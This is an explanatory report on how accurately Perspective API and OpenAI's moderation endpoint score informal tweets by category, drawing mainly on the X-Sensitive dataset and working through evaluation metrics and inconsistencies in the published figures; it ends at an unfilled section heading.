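# Accuracy of Off-the-Shelf Content Moderation Services on Informal Social-Media Text

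## What do Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation endpoint return for a tweet?

Content moderation means finding harmful or unwanted posts on a website or app and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms receive more text than their staff can read, so many operators first send it to a moderation service. This is a hosted classifier that scores text for harmful content and needs no training by the customer. Each type of content it scores, such as profanity or self-harm, is a category, and the list of categories with their definitions is the service's taxonomy. Each score is a number between 0 and 1. Someone must choose a threshold, and text that scores above it is flagged.

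Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint are two well-known off-the-shelf moderation services. Both are free. Researchers and developers use them on tweets (posts on Twitter, now X) and similar informal text, although neither company built its service mainly for such text. Tweets are short, full of slang and casual swearing, and often hard to interpret without the conversation around them.

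### Who built the services, and for whom

Jigsaw began in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas and took its present name in 2016. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces its work on abusive language to a meeting with women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The Jigsaw team concluded that harassment drives people out of online conversations and that human moderators cannot keep up with the volume of comments. In response, the team created Perspective, which gives websites a score for each comment and leaves each website's own software to determine how to use it. Some tools warn a commenter before a message goes out, some sort the moderators' queue by score, and some publish low-scoring comments without human review.

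*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective launched in 2017, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and had the New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb among its users. It also became a standard research tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it: 83 test it as a baseline, 61 use it to evaluate language models, 50 use it to measure online discourse, 29 use it to filter training text, and 18 critique it. The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

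OpenAI built the classifier behind its endpoint for two reasons, according to *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Companies that offer language models want assurance that the models do not produce disallowed text, and some of their customers, such as makers of educational software, need tighter control than others. The current version dates from September 2024, and its main purpose is to help developers protect their users and applications, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). The typical customer is therefore someone building an application on a language model, though the endpoint accepts any text.

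### One tweet, two responses

This section uses an invented tweet as its example: "what a shit week lol, anyone know where i can get some weed tonight". It contains a swear word and an attempt to buy a drug, but it attacks nobody. All scores for it below are also invented, to show the form of a response.

To score the tweet with Perspective, a program sends an AnalyzeComment request containing the text and a list of the attributes the developer wants ("attribute" is Jigsaw's word for a category). Google's *Get started with Perspective API* explains that the doNotStore setting makes Google delete the text after scoring. Perspective returns a score for each requested attribute. Jigsaw sorts the attributes into production models, which it recommends for use, and experimental ones. The definitions in this table paraphrase the reference pages of garak, an open-source tool that tests language models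 and can call Perspective.

| Attribute | Status | What it covers | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Production | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that may drive people away | 0.58 |
| Severe toxicity | Production | Very hateful or aggressive comments; reacts much less to friendly swearing | 0.04 |
| Identity attack | Production | Hateful or negative remarks about someone's identity | 0.02 |
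| Insult | Production | Insulting or inflammatory remarks about a person or group | 0.09 |
| Profanity | Production | Swear words and other obscene language | 0.86 |
| Threat | Production | A stated intention to hurt a person or group | 0.01 |
| Sexually explicit | Experimental | Sexual acts, body parts and other lewd content | 0.04 |
| Flirtation | Experimental | Pickup lines, compliments on looks, innuendo | 0.11 |

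Eight more experimental attributes come from comments that New York Times moderators had tagged: attack on author, attack on commenter, incoherent, inflammatory, likely to reject, obscene, spam and unsubstantial. All the experimental attributes work only in English, while the production ones cover 18 languages. An older description in the R-language *perspective package* lists only toxicity and severe toxicity as production attributes, and warns that the experimental models had less training data and less thorough testing. Jigsaw later moved four of the experimental attributes to production. Sexually explicit stayed experimental, which is easy to overlook because Perspective API's public page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists it beside the production attributes without noting the difference.

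Perspective has no attribute for drugs, so it does not score the second half of the tweet separately. It also does not return a flag. Customers set their own thresholds, and reasonable customers choose differently. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* documents a plugin for comment sections that, by default, rejects comments with a toxicity score above 0.8. The tweet, at 0.58, would pass. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of toxic output from language models, uses a threshold of 0.5 and would count the same tweet as toxic.

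A request to OpenAI's endpoint contains the text and the name of a model, usually omni-moderation-latest. OpenAI describes four fields in the response: an overall yes-or-no value called "flagged", a flag for each of thirteen categories, a score for each category, and whether each score applies to text, an image or both. OpenAI makes the yes-or-no decision itself, but a developer can ignore it and apply a different threshold to the scores.

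| Category | What it covers | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | 0.02 |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment with violence or serious harm | 0.00 |
| hate | Hate against people for their race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, caste, gender, sexual orientation or disability | 0.00 |
| hate/threatening | Hate with violence or serious harm towards the group | 0.00 |
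| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift" | 0.14 |
| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | 0.00 |
| self-harm | Promotion, encouragement or depiction of suicide, cutting or eating disorders | 0.00 |
| self-harm/intent | Statements by people who are harming themselves or intend to | 0.00 |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement to self-harm, or advice on how to do it | 0.00 |
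| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services; sex education is exempt | 0.01 |
| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes anyone under 18 | 0.00 |
| violence | Death, violence or physical injury | 0.00 |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | 0.00 |

OpenAI's endpoint would return "flagged" as false for scores like these. It has no profanity category, so the word that produced Perspective's highest score has little effect on the result. It has no drug category either. The closest is "illicit", which covers advice on how to break the law, and the tweet gives none. A customer looking for posts like this one would get a strong signal about the swearing from Perspective and almost nothing from OpenAI.

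### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for labelling the training data were looser, since annotators could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. Some readers would find the invented tweet's "what a shit week" rude, but few would probably leave a conversation over it. The tweet is therefore probably not toxic under the published definition, but it could be under the labelling instructions.

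Perspective also scores each text without information about its author, its recipient, or the messages before it, so a joke between friends and an attack on a stranger get the same score if the wording is the same.

### What the models learned from

Perspective's models are trained on online comments. *RealToxicityPrompts* describes the 2020 version as a neural network that Jigsaw trained on comments from Wikipedia, the New York Times and other news sites. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe the model that replaced it in 2022. They first trained the model to fill in hidden stretches of text, using general web pages and about 4.6 billion messages and comments, mostly from online forums. They then trained it to recognise toxicity, using 38 million records from the service's live traffic that human annotators had labelled. Most of those records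 are in English.

The 2022 model's design should help with informal posts. It works on raw bytes, the basic units in which computers store text, and learns how to group them. Most language models of the time instead split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which handles misspellings and emoji badly. Even so, Lees and colleagues at Perspective used a collection of tweets to test the model under "distribution shift", meaning on text unlike its training data.

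OpenAI's classifier was trained on the company's production traffic, which is text that customers sent to its language models or received from them. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did badly on this traffic. They attributed this to the production examples usually being much longer and often containing worked examples for the language model to follow, whereas public datasets tend to consist of short texts from Wikipedia, Twitter and similar sites. A classifier trained on long prompts is presumably less accurate on tweets for the same reason. How much less accurate would have to be tested, because OpenAI also added some public data to the training set and used a method that pushes the model towards features common to both kinds of text.

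Harmful examples were scarce in the production traffic. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, so annotators reading at random would have found almost none. OpenAI therefore used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine which texts people label next. Its annotators received some texts chosen at random, some that scored high in a category, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

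This procedure found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random sampling. Where it still found too few, the team used the language model GPT-3 to generate synthetic ones. OpenAI says it used the same cycle of real traffic, active learning, expert labelling and synthetic text for the 2024 model.

### What a score means

Jigsaw's documentation encourages reading a Perspective API score as the share of people who would find a comment toxic, rather than as a measure of how bad the comment is or the probability that it is harmful. In a passage that a user quotes on GitHub, the example is "You are an idiot" with a toxicity score of 0.8, which supposedly indicates that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts on Social Media* (2025) uses the same interpretation, explaining a score of 0.7 as seven people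 in ten.

Hartmann and colleagues reject all of these readings because Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, a balance no real stream of posts has. They argue that a score measures neither severity, nor the share of harmful posts in a stream, nor agreement between annotators. *RealToxicityPrompts* says a score can serve as a probability because Jigsaw adjusts the scores to match observed frequencies. The two positions are closer than they look, since a score can match frequencies in a balanced dataset and still be far off where the balance is different.

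Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. Let s be the score and p the prevalence, the share of all texts in the stream that really are toxic. If toxic and harmless texts in the stream resemble those in the balanced dataset, then

odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p).

For a score of 0.8, the first factor is 4. In a stream where 30% of posts are toxic, the odds are 4 × 0.43, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a probability of 63%. Where only 3% are toxic, the probability is about 11%. Real streams will also differ from Jigsaw's dataset in the kinds of text they contain, so these figures show only the direction and rough size of the problem.

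The illustrative profanity score of 0.86 means that the tweet very probably contains a swear word. It does not measure severity, so a cruder tweet will not necessarily score higher than a milder one.

OpenAI defines its score as the model's confidence that a text or image contains content in a given category. A high score does not mean the content breaks a platform's rules. OpenAI gives the example of a frame from a war film with a violence score above 0.8, which a film website would have no reason to remove. A chatbot's refusal to help with something dangerous can also be flagged because it discusses the danger. OpenAI tells developers to use scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that thresholds may need adjusting when it upgrades the model.

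### How to measure the errors

Tests of these services compare their flags with labels from people. Suppose annotators read 1,000 tweets and find that 40 concern drugs. That is close to the share in X-Sensitive, a set of 8,000 tweets with human labels for six kinds of sensitive content, which Antypas, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media*, introduced; 3.9% of its tweets carry the drugs label. An imaginary service with a drug category then produces these counts:

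| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-related tweets | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Other tweets | 10 | 950 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category, here 20 of 30, or 67%. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the service flags, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Low precision makes a moderator who reviews every flag waste time on harmless posts, while recall matters more to someone who has to keep drug posts out of a dataset.

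F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), usually given on a scale of 0 to 100. Here it is 57. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a service can't get a high F1 by flagging everything (perfect recall, very low precision) or by flagging only the most obvious case.

The same table also gives two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the service flags, 10 of 960, or about 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it fails to flag, 20 of 40, or 50%, and it always equals 100% minus recall. A third of this service's flags are wrong despite the low false positive rate, because there are 24 times as many harmless tweets as drug tweets.

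Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of several classes. If the service reached an F1 of 85 on profanity and 57 on drugs, its macro F1 over the two would be 71, no matter how much more common profanity is. Some studies average over "drugs" and "not drugs" instead. The "not drugs" class is easy to classify, with an F1 of 98 in the table above, so it raises the average to 78 even though the service still misses half the drug posts. A macro F1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which classes it averages.

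All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more drug posts but usually flags more harmless ones too, so recall rises while precision tends to fall. Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold. To calculate it, one ranks the tweets from highest score to lowest, computes the precision down to each tweet that truly belongs to the category, and averages those values. With three drug tweets at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average is 0.72. A random ranking would score about the same as the prevalence, which is 0.04 in the example. OpenAI reports its results this way, as AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve). AUPRC measures how well a model ranks texts, so it doesn't show how well the flags work at the threshold a customer uses.

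Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the most familiar measure but the least useful one here. The imaginary service gets 970 of 1,000 tweets right, or 97%, while a program that never flags anything gets 96% right and finds no drug posts. The problem is worse for rarer categories. Self-harm made up 0.04% of OpenAI's sampled prompts, so a program that never flags would be 99.96% accurate at detecting it. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators, who could have a high rate of agreement with the auditors however they labelled the rare harmful texts. They switched to computing F1 for each category, on ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 50%.

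## How accurate are the services on tweets, category by category?

On tweets, Perspective API detects profanity and sexual content well, attacks on people less reliably, and spam poorly. OpenAI's endpoint performs about as well as Perspective on attacks, somewhat worse on sexual content, and poorly on self-harm. Neither service has a drug category, so neither has an accuracy score for drugs.

Most of this evidence comes from X-Sensitive, the set of 8,000 labelled tweets. Antypas and colleagues released the study in 2024 and published it at a workshop on online abuse in August 2025. They used one collection method and one pool of annotators for all six categories, so the results are easier to compare across categories than if they came from separate datasets. However, some of the published figures should be read with care, and two of Perspective's appear to contradict each other.

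### How Antypas and colleagues chose and labelled the tweets

The taxonomy comes from the community guidelines of several social media platforms.

| Category | What it covers | Share of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | Slurs and swear words, even when aimed at nobody | 30.4% |
| Conflictual language | Hate speech and any other attack on people | 17.3% |
| Sexual content | Pornographic and other sexual content | 9.7% |
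| Drugs | Promoting or glorifying regulated drugs; selling, buying or trying to get them | 3.9% |
| Spam | Irrelevant, unsolicited posts, or posts that draw attention to something outside the platform | 3.4% |
| Self-harm | Depicting, promoting or glorifying harm to oneself, including suicide and eating disorders | 3.0% |
| Not sensitive | None of the above | 51.2% |

A tweet can belong to several categories, and sensitive tweets have 1.4 labels on average. The invented tweet in the previous section, about a "shit week" and some weed, would count as both profanity and drugs.

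Antypas and colleagues collected the tweets by searching for keywords. A short keyword list misses relevant tweets that use other words, so they expanded their lists automatically. They represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from a large collection of tweets so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. They then grouped the starting keywords into clusters, kept the relevant clusters, added the words closest to the centre of each one, and added those words' nearest neighbours. They also checked the lists by hand before and after the expansion, and removed words such as "snow", which can mean cocaine but in most tweets does not.

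This procedure expanded the drug list from 118 terms to 519, the self-harm list from 56 phrases to 734, and the spam list from 76 entries to 767. Profanity, sexual content and conflictual language shared a single list, which grew from 203 entries to 1,322.

Even long keyword lists miss posts that describe self-harm in other words. Those posts never enter the dataset, so services aren't penalized for missing them, and measured recall is probably higher than it would be on all self-harm posts. The harmless tweets are unusually difficult because the same keyword searches found them. Their most characteristic words include "depressing", "triggering" and "depression", which suggests that many came from the self-harm list. A complaint about depression is harder to distinguish from a self-harm post than a football result is, so a service may raise more false alarms here than on randomly chosen tweets.

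The team recruited 523 English speakers as annotators through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. At least three of them read each tweet and answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each category. They had 15 worked examples to consult, and the team excluded people who failed hidden test questions or finished too quickly. Hate speech and other attacks were originally separate categories, but the annotators agreed so little about the difference that the team merged them into conflictual language.

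Agreement was moderate overall. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, compares the disagreement that annotators show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Alpha measures agreement between annotators, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. X-Sensitive's alpha is 0.49 across all the categories and 0.56 for whether a tweet is sensitive at all. If annotators called about half the tweets sensitive, chance disagreement would be 50%, and an alpha of 0.56 would mean that two annotators disagreed on about 22% of tweets. Antypas and colleagues describe this level of agreement as in line with or better than similar studies. The remaining disagreement still limits what any test on these labels can show, since a service that disagrees with the label will often agree with one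 of the annotators.

Age explains little of the disagreement, because alpha across all categories is between 0.47 and 0.51 within every age group. Non-binary annotators reached 0.82 on the simpler question, but there were only 12 of them.

### The scores for each category

Antypas and colleagues tested three systems without adapting them: Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that customers download and run themselves. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column, calculated from the category shares above, gives the F1 of a program that puts every tweet in the category, which is a useful minimum for comparison.

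| Category | Perspective | OpenAI | Llama Guard 2 | Flagging every tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 89.0 | not scored | not scored | 47 |
| Sexual content | 81.0 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 18 |
| Conflictual language | 64.0 | 63.1 | 16.1 | 29 |
| Spam | 53.0 | not scored | not scored | 7 |
| Self-harm | not scored | 46.3 | 43.6 | 6 |
| Drugs | not scored | not scored | not scored | 8 |
| Not sensitive | 44.0 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 0 |
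| Sensitive or not (binary) | 70.0 | 72.0 | 55.0 | 33 |

Perspective's F1 score of 89.0 for profanity is close to the 90.6 of the best model that the team fine-tuned on X-Sensitive itself. An F1 score also sets a minimum for precision and recall. Neither can be lower than F1 / (2 − F1), with F1 as a fraction, which is the value one takes when the other is 100%. This minimum is 80% for Perspective on profanity but only 30% for OpenAI on self-harm. OpenAI's service might therefore find 30% of self-harm posts with no false alarms, or nearly all of them with many false alarms. Someone who wants to identify users in danger would need to see precision and recall separately, because F1 alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

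Llama Guard 2 scored 16.1 for conflictual language, lower than it would have got by flagging every tweet. This is probably mainly because the team counted only Llama Guard's "Hate" category, while X-Sensitive's category includes attacks on anyone for any reason. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Content Moderation*, found a similar pattern with the next version, Llama Guard 3. It classed 69% of offensive but non-hateful tweets as normal, compared with 20% of hateful tweets. They suggest this may be because the model has no general harassment category.

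The team also had to match categories for the other two systems. For OpenAI, they combined harassment and hate into conflictual language and left out the violence categories. For Perspective, they used the toxicity attribute, which covers rude comments as well as attacks. They don't state the threshold they applied to Perspective's scores, and its F1 depends on that threshold.

### What the overall scores imply

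Perspective and OpenAI have close binary scores, 70.0 and 72.0, but their scores for "not sensitive" are 44.0 and 75.9, which suggests that they treat harmless tweets very differently. Perspective's two scores can't both be right as the study describes them.

The binary score is supposed to be a macro F1, the average of the F1 for sensitive tweets and the F1 for harmless ones. If the average is 70.0 and the harmless tweets have an F1 of 44.0, the sensitive tweets must have an F1 of 96.0. Suppose there are 1,000 tweets in the dataset's proportions, 488 sensitive and 512 harmless. The F1 of either class is

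F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors),

where "errors" counts both false alarms and misses. For sensitive tweets, "correct" is at most 488, so an F1 of 96.0 allows no more than about 41 errors. At least 471 of the 512 harmless tweets would then be free of flags, and their F1 would be about 96, not 44.

Starting from the "not sensitive" F1 of 44.0 leads to the same conclusion. With that score, macro F1 is highest if Perspective flags every sensitive tweet and 368 of the 512 harmless ones. Flagging fewer harmless tweets would raise the score above 44.0. The F1 for sensitive tweets would then be 72.6 and macro F1 would be 58.3, so no single set of flags gives both a "not sensitive" F1 of 44.0 and a macro F1 of 70.0.

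One possible explanation is that the team used different rules for the two figures. They write that they used 12 of Perspective's 16 attributes, but their appendix matches only four (toxicity, profanity, sexually explicit and spam) to X-Sensitive categories. Flagging a tweet when any of 12 attributes is high would produce many more flags than checking only four.

The 70.0 may also be the F1 for sensitive tweets alone rather than a macro F1, which would make it compatible with the 44.0. The caption of the results table specifies macro F1 for the fine-tuned and prompted models but only "F1 scores" for the unadapted systems, although the text describes OpenAI's 72.0 as a macro F1.

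Under either interpretation, the numbers of false alarms and misses can be worked out from the two published scores. Let a be the number of harmless tweets that a service flags and b the number of sensitive tweets that it misses, again per 1,000 tweets. Then

F1 (sensitive) = 2(488 − b) / (2(488 − b) + a + b)

F1 (not sensitive) = 2(512 − a) / (2(512 − a) + a + b).

Solving these two equations gives the following estimates. They assume that the same flags produced both published scores.

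| System | Meaning of the binary score | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Macro F1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| Perspective | F1 for sensitive tweets | 56% | 93% | 70% |
| OpenAI | Macro F1 | 79% | 60% | 16% |
| OpenAI | F1 for sensitive tweets | 76% | 68% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Macro F1 | 68% | 30% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 2 | F1 for sensitive tweets | 67% | 47% | 22% |

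If the second interpretation is right, Perspective flagged nearly all the sensitive tweets but also 70% of the harmless ones. Its F1 of 70.0 for sensitive tweets would then be only about four points above the 66 that flagging every tweet would give. Little can be inferred from this about the individual attributes, since the profanity attribute could be accurate even if a combination of several attributes flagged far too many tweets. But it is a reason not to treat a tweet as harmful whenever any Perspective score is high.

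OpenAI's endpoint had the opposite trade-off. It didn't flag at least 80% of harmless tweets, but it missed 32% to 40% of the sensitive ones. Many of those misses occurred because OpenAI doesn't try to detect profanity, the largest category in X-Sensitive.

All three systems scored well below the best fine-tuned model, which had a binary macro F1 of 85.6. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) prompted two general language models to classify X-Sensitive's validation and test tweets. They report binary F1 scores of 84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82 for GPT-5.2.

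### How precise the scores are

The study's test set has about 2,000 tweets, so the rarer categories depend on few examples. At 3.0%, self-harm accounts for about 60. The usual 95% margin of error for a recall of r measured on n posts is

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

With r = 0.5 and n = 60, the margin is about 0.13, so a measured recall of 50% could correspond to anything from 37% to 63% on a much larger set of similar posts. Spam, with about 68 test tweets, has a margin of 12 points at the same recall. The margin is about 6 points for sexual content at a recall of 80%, and 2 points for profanity at 90%. F1 has similar uncertainty, and is also affected by chance variation in the number of false alarms.

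The gap between Perspective's 89.0 for profanity and OpenAI's 46.3 for self-harm is far too large to be due to sampling error. On self-harm, OpenAI's lead over Llama Guard 2, 46.3 to 43.6, is too small to be meaningful. If OpenAI's recall was about 50%, missing two more self-harm posts would have erased it. Perspective and OpenAI are also effectively tied on conflictual language, where Perspective leads by 0.9 points.

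The test set probably has 2,000 tweets, but the reported sizes are inconsistent. Antypas and colleagues give 6,000 tweets for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, which add up to 9,000, but the dataset has 8,000. The listing in *Sensitive Content*, the Cardiff NLP research group's collection on the sharing site Hugging Face, also shows about 8,000 rows, so one of the three sizes is wrong. The error is unlikely to be in the test set's size, because they describe 1,016 test tweets as approximately half of that set. Most likely, the training set has 5,000 tweets or the 6,000 includes the validation set.

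Those 1,016 tweets share no search keywords with the training tweets. The team kept them separate to check whether fine-tuned models had learned more than a list of words. This separation doesn't matter for Perspective or OpenAI's endpoint, because the team did not train either one on X-Sensitive.

### How the labelling rule affects the scores

X-Sensitive has an unusual rule for combining annotators' answers. A tweet receives a label only if at least one annotator says "yes" and nobody says "no".

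Antypas and colleagues say they avoided a majority vote to make the dataset more realistic and challenging, and to give more weight to finding potentially sensitive content. Their rule does label more tweets when annotators are unsure. For example, one "yes" and two "not sure" answers produce a label, which they wouldn't under a majority vote. But the rule labels fewer tweets when some annotators say "yes" and others say "no". Suppose each of three annotators has a 70% chance of saying "yes" to a borderline tweet and otherwise says "no". A majority vote would label the tweet 78% of the time, but X-Sensitive's rule would label it only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 24% with a fourth annotator.

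Many tweets that most annotators considered sensitive may therefore count as harmless. If two people read the invented tweet as an attempt to buy weed and a third reads it as idle talk, it doesn't get the drugs label. A service that flags such a tweet gets a false positive, which lowers its measured precision. Measured recall is probably higher, because the tweets that do have a label are mostly ones whose label nobody disputed, and these should be easier to recognise. F1 could therefore rise or fall. The team planned to release the individual annotators' answers with the dataset, which would let others recalculate the scores under a majority vote.

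### Perspective's possible advantage on sexual content

Perspective's 81.0 for sexual content may be too high, because Antypas and colleagues appear to have used Perspective while building the dataset. In defining the category, they write that they downloaded more than 50 datasets of abusive language and scored them with Perspective's sexually explicit attribute. They then used the results to fine-tune their own classifier for sexual content.

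The paper doesn't explain what this classifier was for, but it mentions a "phase 1 classifier" for self-harm, which suggests classifiers were used to select tweets for annotation. If sexual tweets were selected this way, the dataset would contain more of the sexual content that Perspective recognises and less of the kind it misses. This would give Perspective an advantage over OpenAI and Llama Guard 2, which scored 73.0 and 75.5. People still decided the final labels, so Perspective's false alarms could not have passed directly into the dataset. The selection would probably have raised Perspective's recall, but by an unknown amount. Its eight-point lead over OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that it is better at detecting sexual tweets.

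### Which OpenAI model the study tested

Antypas and colleagues list 18 categories for OpenAI's endpoint, but only 11 are distinct, because seven appear twice with different punctuation, such as "self_harm" and "self-harm". The repetition shouldn't affect the scores, since both versions of each name map to the same X-Sensitive category, except for graphic violence, which the team left out.

The list of categories lacks "illicit" and "illicit/violent", two of the 13 categories in the model that OpenAI released on 26 September 2024, so the study almost certainly tested the previous model. The current model could do better or worse than the reported scores of 73.0, 63.1 and 46.3 on the same tweets.

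### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI's June 2026 document for developers gives the current model's average precision scores, on a scale of 0 to 1. They come from tests OpenAI ran when it released the model in September 2024. The table compares them with those that Markov and colleagues published in 2022 for OpenAI's first model and for Perspective.

| Category | Perspective, 2022 | OpenAI, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
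|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.871 (approximate match) | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual/minors | not scored | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Violence/graphic | not scored | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | not scored | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Self-harm/intent | not scored | not scored | 0.826 |
| Self-harm/instructions | not scored | not scored | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.390 (approximate match) | 0.619 | 0.832 |
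| Harassment/threatening | not scored | not scored | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate/threatening | not scored | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Illicit | not scored | not scored | 0.747 |
| Illicit/violent | not scored | not scored | 0.725 |

Both documents refer to the same public release of test texts. The newer table has categories that didn't exist in 2022, so OpenAI must have added to the texts or their labels since then, and the two OpenAI columns are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's performance appears to have improved a lot in harassment and violence, slightly in self-harm, and not at all in hate.

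The 0.841 for self-harm can't be compared directly with the 46.3 from X-Sensitive, partly because the first is average precision and the second is F1. The gap therefore doesn't show that the service loses almost half its accuracy on tweets. Average precision depends only on how the service ranks the tweets, while F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging them. In the previous section's example, the three drug tweets were at ranks 1, 3 and 6, for an average precision of 0.72. F1 is 50 if the threshold admits only the top tweet, 40 if it admits the top two, and 67 if it admits the top three. A service can therefore rank tweets well and still have a low F1 because its threshold is in the wrong place.

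The test texts also differ. According to Markov and colleagues, the public release consists of text from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and text generated by language models. OpenAI labelled it according to its own taxonomy, so the definitions in the test match those the model learned. X-Sensitive takes its definitions from social media guidelines, and a different group of annotators labelled it under a different rule. Average precision also depends on how common a category is in the test set, and OpenAI's document does not give that information. Finally, the 46.3 comes from the older model.

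The figures show how the categories compare under conditions that favour the service. Sexual content scores highest, at 0.950. Self-harm is well behind, and hate and illicit advice are lower still. Sexual content was also OpenAI's best category on X-Sensitive. But self-harm scores above hate in OpenAI's own test and below conflictual language on X-Sensitive. Something about self-harm in tweets, or about how X-Sensitive samples and labels it, makes the category harder there (discussed in a later section).

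### Older and newer tests on tweets

In the 2022 paper, Markov and colleagues also compared OpenAI's first model with Perspective on two parts of TweetEval, a public collection of tweet classification tasks. The hate part had 2,970 test tweets and the offensive-language part had 860.

| TweetEval task | Perspective | OpenAI, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| Offensive language (approximate match) | 0.792 | 0.702 |

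These are average precision scores. OpenAI did better on hate and Perspective did better on offensive language. Perspective's lead on offensive language is probably due in part to how the team matched the categories. For Perspective, the team took the highest of five scores: toxicity, severe toxicity, threat, insult and identity attack. For OpenAI, they used only harassment, a category OpenAI was still improving and had not yet released. Rude tweets that harass nobody would therefore have counted against OpenAI more than against Perspective.

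The paper's other results depended heavily on the source of the labels. On texts that OpenAI had labelled, its model beat Perspective in all four categories that both could score. On comments from a Jigsaw dataset, Perspective won four out of five, even though OpenAI had trained its model on another part of that dataset. TweetEval is a more neutral test because neither company created it, and each service won once there.

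Markov and colleagues also found that an early version of the model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign. They attributed this to academic training sets that contained only short tweets, many of them hateful, and added synthetic examples to correct it. They also said the model handled typos and deliberate misspellings poorly, a problem they had only partly solved.

These results are out of date because OpenAI has replaced the 2022 model. Its 2026 document lists TweetEval as one of its test sets but includes no TweetEval results for the new model.

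Independent researchers have since tested the current model on tweets, though only for some types of content. In the study that included Llama Guard 3, AlDahoul and colleagues also ran omni-moderation-latest on a public dataset of about 25,000 tweets. The dataset's creators found the tweets by searching for terms from a hate speech list. Annotators classed 5.8% of them as hate speech, 77.4% as offensive but not hateful, and 16.8% as neither.

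OpenAI's model left more than 80% of the harmless tweets alone. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 did about as well on harmless tweets, but they missed 16% to 17% of the hateful tweets and 32% to 34% of the offensive ones, more than OpenAI's model missed in either category. AlDahoul and colleagues judged OpenAI's model the best of the seven they tested for this task, ahead of general language models such as GPT-4o, because its rates of missed harmful tweets and wrongly flagged harmless ones were both fairly low. However, it often labelled hate speech as harassment, which matters to a customer who wants to count hate speech but not to one who removes both.

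Their second tweet dataset had 39,650 posts about gender-based violence. The model gave the violence label to 89% of the tweets about sexual violence, but it missed many of those about emotional and economic violence. OpenAI's violence category mostly doesn't cover posts like one about a husband who controls his wife's money. Unlike the X-Sensitive results, these don't measure how often the model flags harmless tweets, because every tweet in the dataset is about violence of some kind.

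Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, tested OpenAI's service on ten combined human-labelled datasets, some of tweets and others of Reddit comments or forum posts. They relabelled every text as safe or unsafe, and the service reached a macro F1 of 77 on all the texts together, so the score doesn't show how accurate it is on tweets alone. They call the service "OpenAI Moderator", which could refer to more than one version, so the result may not describe the current model.

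Machlovi and colleagues also print individual tweets with their labels, including some from the hate speech dataset that AlDahoul and colleagues used. One is "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child". The original annotators put it in a category that the study treats as unsafe, and OpenAI's service labeled it safe, so it counts as an error by the service. Most readers would probably also consider it safe. All these scores include some errors of this kind, and someone would have to read the disputed tweets to find out how many.

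Neither of these newer studies tested the OpenAI service on tweets about self-harm. The best available figure for that category is still the 46.3 from X-Sensitive, which was measured on about 60 posts with an older model.

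## Does detecting profanity and sexual language mean detecting harm?

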